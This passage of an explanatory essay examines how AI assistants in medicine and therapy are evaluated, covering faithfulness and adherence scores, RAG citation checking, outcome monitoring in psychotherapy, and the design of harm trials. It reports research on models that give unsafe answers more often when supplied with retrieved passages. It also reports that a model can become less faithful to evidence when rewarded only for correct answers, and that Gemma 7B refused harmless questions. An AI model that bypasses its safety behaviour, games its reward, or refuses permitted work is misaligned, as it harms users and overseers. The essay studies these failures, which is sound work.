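If an answer makes ten claims and the evidence supports eight, contradicts one and doesn't address the other, its faithfulness is 80 per cent and its contradiction rate is 10 per cent. These rates don't show whether the contradicted claim is about a dangerous side effect, so *MedRAGChecker* also calculates an error rate for safety-critical claims, such as those linking a drug to a disease or an adverse event. If the answer contained only one such claim and it was wrong, that rate would be 100 per cent.

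*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) uses the approved documents only to check answers. The model answers without them, then the system looks up evidence for each claim and revises the answer. This makes it easier to trace each correction to the passage that led to it. The paper applies the method to four European cardiology guidelines and audits all the output instead of a sample, because a model can do well on medical exams without matching the current version of a guideline.

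Automatic checkers make mistakes too. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SourceCheckup, which tests whether the sources that models cite support their medical statements. It was run on more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources from five models. GPT-4's judgments on whether a source supported a statement agreed with those of a panel of doctors 88 per cent of the time.

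That is good enough to compare models but less suited to checking single answers. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 claims lack support, and that the checker correctly classifies 88 per cent of both supported and unsupported claims. It would catch 88 of the unsupported claims and miss 12, but it would also flag 108 supported ones. If the assistant deleted everything the checker flagged, it would delete more supported claims than unsupported ones, possibly including a warning that the user needed.

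A checker that compares an answer only with its passages also can't detect a bad passage. The answer about abortion law would probably have passed, because the cited case did describe the old standard.

*MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that when a model runs its own searches, rewarding it only for correct final answers can make it less faithful to the evidence, because it controls both what it finds and what it writes. Training meant to reduce misreading therefore has to reward the model's use of the evidence as well.

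### Safe documents and unsafe answers

Adding documents can also weaken a model's refusals. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, gave eleven models more than 5,000 questions that a model should refuse, with and without passages from Wikipedia. An automatic judge rated the answers. Most of the models gave unsafe answers more often when they had the passages, even though about 95 per cent of the sets of passages contained nothing harmful. For Llama 3 8B, one of the safer models, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 per cent without passages to 7.9 per cent with safe passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate changed very little.

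Although instructed to use only the passages, the models often added material from memory that they would have withheld if asked the same question without the passages. An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse a question asked on its own, and that a request to answer from documents looks different enough that the training doesn't apply. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

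One model, Gemma 7B, seemed safe when given documents mainly because it used them badly. It also refused 22 per cent of a set of harmless questions answerable from Wikipedia.

These models are old, and Wikipedia is much broader than most approved collections, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a hospital's assistant. But a developer who tested a model's refusals before connecting it to documents would have to test them again afterwards.

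### A faithful answer for a different case

An assistant can correctly report a valid passage that does not apply to the person who asked. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, it replied with a case about deadlines in the tax court. Sources that did not apply contributed to 38 per cent of its hallucinated answers.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should focus on whether the cited source supports the claim. A real citation supports a legal claim only if it has authority in the relevant place and court on the relevant date. The same standard makes sense in medicine, where a dose recommended for adults may be wrong for a child.

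Newer tools still have trouble when a question involves several sets of rules. In Vals AI's test, scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that covered more than one jurisdiction, although there were only 14 such questions. The problem may be larger than the other questions showed, because the instructions usually named the jurisdiction.

To prevent such errors, an assistant has to get the missing facts about the user, as the kidney-care chatbot did when it asked for a potassium level before answering a question about bananas. This makes the conversation longer, and someone has to decide in advance which facts matter. Relying on users to volunteer these facts is risky because, although lawyers know to mention the jurisdiction, a patient who asks about bananas may not know that the answer depends on a blood test.

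## Can adherence scores stand in for outcomes?

A high adherence or faithfulness score can't stand in for good outcomes, though a low one can be a useful warning. Both scores measure only how closely the assistant's behavior matched a text, not what happened to the person afterwards. Developers still have a reason to use them, because a program can score a conversation minutes after it ends, whereas finding out whether someone is less depressed takes weeks and depends on that person answering a questionnaire.

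### What each score leaves out

The two scores differ in some important ways, but neither shows whether the manual or source was the right one, or whether the assistant applied it well.

| | Adherence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| What the scorer checks | Actions the manual prescribes or forbids | Claims in the answer |
| What the scorer compares them with | A manual that someone chose in advance | Passages the system found for this question |
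| Does a missing step or warning lower the score? | Yes, if the manual requires it | No |

An assistant can get an undeserved high score more easily on faithfulness than on adherence. Its answers are checked against passages that its own search picked, so it gets full marks for accurately repeating the wrong page. Therapists would also score well on adherence if they could pick a new manual for every session. If an answer to the midwife in Zanzibar lists only two of the three warning signs, it still scores 100 per cent for faithfulness, because the guide supports both claims. Its adherence score would be lower if the protocol required all three.

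### An invented example

The following figures are invented. A hospital's assistant answers 1,000 questions from approved guidelines. The source is correct for 95 per cent of them, the search finds the right passage for 90 per cent, the model uses its passages faithfully in 92 per cent, and the answer fits the person who asked in 85 per cent. If these are independent, the share of answers that pass all four tests is

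0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.85 ≈ 0.67.

About 330 of the 1,000 answers therefore fail somewhere, although the faithfulness score reads 92 per cent.

Real failures probably aren't independent. A patient with an unusual combination of illnesses may be hard to search for and also a poor fit for the guideline, so the same answer would fail twice. The share of answers that pass everything could range from 62 per cent, if the failures never overlap, to 85 per cent, if they overlap as much as possible. It can't reach 92 per cent, because 15 per cent of the answers don't fit the person.

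A team that watched only the faithfulness score might also work on the wrong problem. Raising faithfulness from 92 to 99 per cent would lift the share of sound answers only from 67 to 72 per cent. Raising the fit from 85 to 95 per cent would lift that share from 67 to 75 per cent, but the faithfulness score would not change.

An answer that passes all four tests may still not help, because the person has to understand it and be able to act on it.

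### What happens when someone raises the score

Adherence scores are useful for improving a service only if raising them also improves outcomes. A correlation between the two doesn't establish this, so the most relevant studies are those in which researchers tried to raise adherence.

The training in Vanderbilt II and the support in the Norwegian psychosis services, both described earlier, raised adherence scores but brought patients no clear lasting benefit. Neither study was strong enough to rule out such a benefit.

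Low scores are more informative than high ones, at least when the rule guards against a known danger. If an assistant skips the question about suicidal plans, or makes a payment without the required second signature, a developer doesn't need a correlation with outcomes to know something is wrong. A list of serious breaches is more useful for finding such failures than an overall percentage.

### Does the evidence on therapists apply to assistants?

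Adherence could predict outcomes better for assistants than for therapists, because it varies little among trained therapists but a great deal among assistants, as the tests of rule-breaking agents showed. If assistants' adherence varied three times as much as that of therapists in trials, and each extra point helped as much as it does for therapists, the correlation of 0.06 would become about 0.18. Adherence scores would then be useful for rejecting the worst assistants, but less useful for choosing among the good ones, whose scores would be close together.

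Therapists also notice distress without being told to, and most will stop an exercise if a client starts crying, even if the manual doesn't cover it. An assistant may carry on, as Tessa did after "Don't eat", so relying on the same adherence score may miss more harm with an assistant than with a therapist.

But this difference is easy to exaggerate, because therapists are bad at noticing when a patient is slowly getting worse. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which clinicians predicted which of their 550 patients would deteriorate. They named three, and 40 deteriorated. A generative assistant will also often, though not reliably, respond to obvious distress without a specific instruction.

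The third reason for caution is scale. A therapist with a bad manual can harm the patients on one caseload, and colleagues with the same manual will each depart from it in their own way. An assistant may follow the same bad instruction with millions of people at once, and the better it adheres, the more of them it may harm. A developer can also correct the instruction for everyone at once, which no one can do with therapists, but must first find out that it does harm, and an adherence score won't show that.

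However, adherence to a checklist is easier to score than appropriateness, whoever is following it. Software could count the phases that the behavioural activation chatbot completed, but clinicians were needed to question whether the evening nap was appropriate. In both fields, people are likely to end up reporting the quality that is easiest to count.

A strong objection is that responsiveness may have hidden the benefit of adherence in therapists, and that a developer can avoid this problem by assigning strictness at random. Adherence might then be a good proxy for outcomes in assistants even though it has been a poor one in therapists. The correlation of 0.06 therefore shouldn't simply be applied to assistants.

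The case for applying findings about therapists to assistants doesn't depend on that number, though. Psychological debriefing failed to prevent PTSD, and an assistant that delivered it perfectly would have no obvious way to do better. The gap between following a protocol and helping someone exists for both therapists and assistants, but we can't infer from therapists how wide it will be for a particular assistant.

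### Watching the patients instead

The alternative is to measure how people are doing while there is still time to change course. In *routine outcome monitoring*, patients fill in a short questionnaire regularly, often before every session, and the therapist sees the results. The more advanced systems work in four steps:

1. The system uses data from earlier patients to work out how symptoms usually change in people who start at a similar level.
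2. It compares each new score with that expected course.
3. If the patient is doing much worse than expected, it alerts the therapist that the patient is "not on track".
4. Some systems then offer clinical support tools, such as extra questions about the alliance or the patient's motivation, with suggestions for dealing with whatever they reveal.

In a hypothetical example, a patient starts with a depression score of 18, and similar patients usually score between 8 and 16 by the fifth session. A score of 19 at that point would trigger an alert. Unlike an adherence check, the alert doesn't depend on whether the therapist followed the manual. It can therefore detect problems caused by a bad manual, a badly chosen one or a clumsy application of a good one, though it can't identify which of these was the cause.

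*Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (De Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) pooled 58 studies with 21,699 patients. Symptoms improved slightly more when therapists or patients received feedback (*d* = 0.15, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.20). With an effect of that size, about 56 per cent of patients with feedback do better than the average patient without it.

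The effect of feedback is small, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.07, which is hardly more than the figure for adherence. Most of the feedback studies were randomised, so their result is reasonable evidence that adding feedback causes a small improvement. The adherence figure describes how well a score predicts improvement, and nobody knows how much of that link is causal.

In this meta-analysis, the benefit was barely larger for patients who were not on track (*d* = 0.17), although one would expect it to be concentrated among them, since an alert gives their therapists a reason to do something different. The effect for these patients was 0.04 when therapists received raw scores, 0.12 when they received a comparison to the expected course, and 0.36 when they received clinical support tools. It also depended on the monitoring system. The effect was 0.36 when de Jong and colleagues analysed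 only the studies in an earlier review that had reported a larger benefit, and 0.03 in a set of studies of another popular system.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Measurement Feedback Systems* included only randomised trials. Its overall effect was almost the same (0.14), but the effect for patients not on track was larger (0.29, interval 0.11 to 0.46). About a fifth of the trials it found had not reported results in a usable form. If those results were mostly disappointing, the true effects are smaller.

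### Does monitoring prevent harm?

The evidence that monitoring prevents deterioration is suggestive at best. In the 2021 meta-analysis, an average of 4.6 per cent of patients deteriorated with feedback and 5.4 per cent without it. The odds ratio was 1.16 in favour of feedback, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.35, which just includes no effect. If the difference is real, services would have to monitor about 125 patients to prevent one deterioration. Detecting a difference that small in a single trial would take about 11,600 people in each group, which helps explain why the question remains open.

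Feedback reduced dropout from an average of 24.5 to 20.9 per cent. This could matter as much as the change in symptoms, because someone who leaves early may lose help they needed. But dropout included people who left the study or attended fewer than three sessions, so it doesn't directly measure how many people lost help they needed.

Monitoring may also do harm. With feedback, patients tended to deteriorate less often in studies that trained therapists to use the system, but more often in studies that did not. In their 2024 review, de Jong and colleagues suggest that warnings can demoralise therapists who get no guidance on how to respond. They also cite possible harm from feedback in patients with severe mood disorders or in hospital treatment for personality disorders. A trial registered by the University of Bergamo, *Routine Outcome Monitoring and Feedback Informed Therapy in Italy (FIT-ITALY)*,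 compares basic feedback with feedback that includes support tools and training, which should help to show how much difference the guidance makes.

In some trials, up to half of the therapists didn't use the feedback they got to make decisions, and in one, a third never opened a report. The benefit of acting on feedback may therefore be larger than the reported averages. But researchers often used the same questionnaire to provide the feedback and to measure the final result. Patients who know their therapist watches a particular score may start to answer the questionnaire differently, which would make even an outcome measure a slightly unreliable proxy.

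People hope manuals will protect patients from the weakest therapists, and there is some evidence that monitoring does this. Delgadillo, Deisenhofer and colleagues (2022) found that feedback narrowed the gap in outcomes between more and less effective therapists and improved outcomes overall.

### Predicting who will not improve

Recent trials have tried to give therapists better warnings by using machine learning. The results so far are mixed.

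Hisler, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a deep-learning client outcome prediction tool as feedback*, tested a model that used each client's changing depression and anxiety scores to predict whether they would improve, and that had been right about 84 per cent of the time in earlier data. They randomly assigned 51 therapists, who supported people through online CBT in an English health service, to see the predictions or not. The model placed each client in one of five categories, from "very unlikely to improve" to "very likely to improve", and updated its prediction as new scores came in.

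Among the 1,034 clients in the analysis, depression and anxiety fell equally in both groups. Clients whose therapists saw the predictions completed about 10 per cent more activities, but the extra use brought no detectable extra benefit, as in the trial that compared Limbic Care with a workbook. The prediction trial was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.16, so a big overall benefit is unlikely.

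An exploratory analysis found that clients who were not on track were about 5 per cent more likely to improve reliably in depression if their therapist had the tool. It found no such difference for anxiety. The researchers ran four tests of this kind on symptoms, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about one in five. Hisler works for Amwell, whose platform delivered the treatment.

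The therapists may also have had too little opportunity to use the warnings, since they mostly supported clients with a short written message about every ten days. And the model classed more than 60 per cent of clients as not on track, so its warnings did little to narrow down who needed attention.

Another trial, with 538 patient-therapist pairs in a CBT clinic, combined warnings with a recommended strategy for the first ten sessions. The feedback had no overall effect. Patients did about 0.3 standard deviations better when their therapists followed the recommended strategy. But the therapists decided whether to follow it, so this is another correlation between adherence and outcome, with the same problems as the others.

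The best result comes from online treatment for insomnia. Researchers identified 102 patients at risk of treatment failure and randomly assigned half of them to an adapted version. Adapting the treatment cut the odds of failure by about two-thirds. It also took therapists an extra 14 minutes per patient each week, so the extra attention may explain part of the benefit. Even then, the alert would still be useful for deciding which patients should get that time.

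*Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial* (Bjurner, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish trial that applies a similar approach to depression, social anxiety and panic disorder. Therapists in one group receive machine-learning warnings and instructions for adapting the treatment. Those in the other group get a false explanation of the study so that they too believe they are testing something new, a clever way to rule out the effect of enthusiasm. The trial has 401 patients, but its main comparison covers only those at risk. If about 40 per cent are at risk, as in the insomnia trial, the researchers can reliably detect only an effect of about 0.44 or more.

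All of these systems alert a human therapist. An assistant that works alone has nobody to alert, so its developer would have to decide who acts on a warning and how. Weekly questionnaires are also too slow for someone who mentions suicide during a conversation. Outcome monitoring could replace adherence as the main measure of whether an assistant helps, but the assistant would still need a crisis check.

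### Writing flexibility into the protocol

If good therapists adjust to their patients, perhaps the protocol should include those adjustments. In *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training*, Boswell, Constantino and colleagues (2024) propose training therapists in "if-then" responses. Therapists would learn to notice markers that something needs attention, such as strain in the alliance, doubts about changing, little hope that the treatment will work, or an alert from outcome monitoring, and to respond in ways that research suggests may help.

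For example, if a patient argues with an exercise or withdraws from it, the therapist stops and invites them to talk about the problem. The therapist acknowledges the patient's experience and accepts part of the responsibility before deciding whether to return to the exercise. If the patient has doubts about changing, the therapist switches to motivational interviewing, which draws out the patient's own reasons for change. Under rules like these, the therapist would have broken the protocol by continuing to explain the cognitive model to the woman who had seen her husband with someone else.

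This would make adherence a better measure, because a rater could check both whether the planned exercise took place and whether the therapist had responded to the patient. The idea also suits software, which can follow many conditional rules. The kidney-care chatbot's potassium check was a simple example of such a rule.

How well the approach works is much less certain. Boswell and colleagues cite several studies in which it helped, but also a meta-analysis that found that training therapists to repair strains in the alliance had no reliable overall effect on outcomes, though results were better in CBT than in psychodynamic therapy. They acknowledge that little evidence shows which response suits which kind of strain or what a therapist should do after a particular alert, and that nobody knows whether ordinary services could use the full approach. MATCH, whose flowcharts work in a similar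 way, has had mixed results.

One of their arguments for letting therapists improvise is that there was no clear difference between therapy with and without a manual in six small comparisons. This is weaker support than they suggest, because a result like that doesn't favour either approach.

For an assistant, the hard part is recognising when a rule's condition is met. A program can easily detect a high potassium level, but a reluctant "maybe" is much harder to detect, as CRBoT showed. This also means an adherence score can mislead in a new way. If the assistant misses the marker, it never applies the rule, and a score based only on the markers it detected will record no error. To find these misses, someone would have to read a sample of the conversations in which no rule was triggered.

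### A trial that could answer the question

The most direct test would randomly assign people to versions of an assistant that differ only in how strictly the protocol constrains the model. All versions would use the same model, app and approved manual. In the loose version, the model would receive the aims of the treatment and could use any method to pursue them. In the strict version, a program would enforce the order of the steps and restrict the model to approved techniques. Neither the participants nor the people assessing them would know who had which version.

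Every version would need the same crisis check, because withholding one would be hard to justify. The trial would therefore test what the rest of the protocol adds. It should also admit people at some risk of suicide, whom earlier trials mostly excluded, and have clinicians available.

Average symptoms would be only one of the results. The researchers would also count three kinds of harm:

- **Worsening.** One definition would be a rise of at least six points on a 27-point depression scale. *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment* reports a consensus among experts that a short-term rise in symptoms can be a normal part of treatment, but may count as an adverse reaction if, for instance, the person drops out because of it. The trial should therefore distinguish brief worsening from worsening that lasts or drives people away.
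- **Missed help.** Assessors would use interviews and health records to find people who needed a clinician and didn't see one, including those the assistant had refused to help or wrongly reassured.
- **Serious events.** These include suicide attempts, hospital admissions and injuries from acting on wrong advice.

A symptom scale may miss some of what patients mean by getting worse. *Deterioration in mental health*, a study of patients' own accounts, found that an overwhelming sense of depletion was a central part of the experience. Researchers who use such a scale should also ask patients about depletion and everyday life.

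The timing of the questions also matters. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* reports a trial in which some people received general feedback on their depression score and others received none. After one month, depression had worsened in 5.7 per cent of those with feedback and 2.9 per cent of those without. After six months, the figures were 4.1 per cent with feedback and 6.8 per cent without. Neither difference was statistically reliable, but measuring only at one month could have left a different impression from measuring only at six.

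### How many people it would take

For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

By this formula, a trial would need 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 people in each group, to detect a fall in serious harm from 2 to 1 per cent. On average, 46 people would come to serious harm in one group and 23 in the other. To detect a fall from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, the trial would need about 23,500 people per group. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in average symptoms takes only about 390 per group, which helps to explain why many more trials can measure benefit than harm.

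These numbers hold only if everyone provides data. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* had results after treatment for only about half of its participants. At that rate, a trial would have to recruit about 4,600 people per group. But recruiting more people wouldn't fix the bias if those who got worse were the ones who stopped answering. Health records would help, because researchers can check them for people who no longer open the app.

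The same trial could also test outcome monitoring. Half of the people in each group, chosen at random, would answer weekly questionnaires, and a clinician would contact anyone who wasn't on track. If about 4,600 people provided data, the researchers could compare the strict version with the loose one, and monitoring with no monitoring, with about 2,300 people on each side of both comparisons. Using the same people for both comparisons works only if monitoring helps about equally in both versions. It's quite possible that monitoring mainly helps people who do badly under the strict version, and the researchers would need a much larger trial to detect that difference.

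Finally, the researchers should score adherence and faithfulness in every conversation, so that the trial also tests whether those scores track harm. If the strict version had much higher adherence but harmed just as many people, a high score would be poor evidence of that assistant's safety. If harm fell as adherence rose, the case for using the score would be stronger, but only for that manual. Developers would need several such trials with different protocols before they could reasonably rely on adherence alone.
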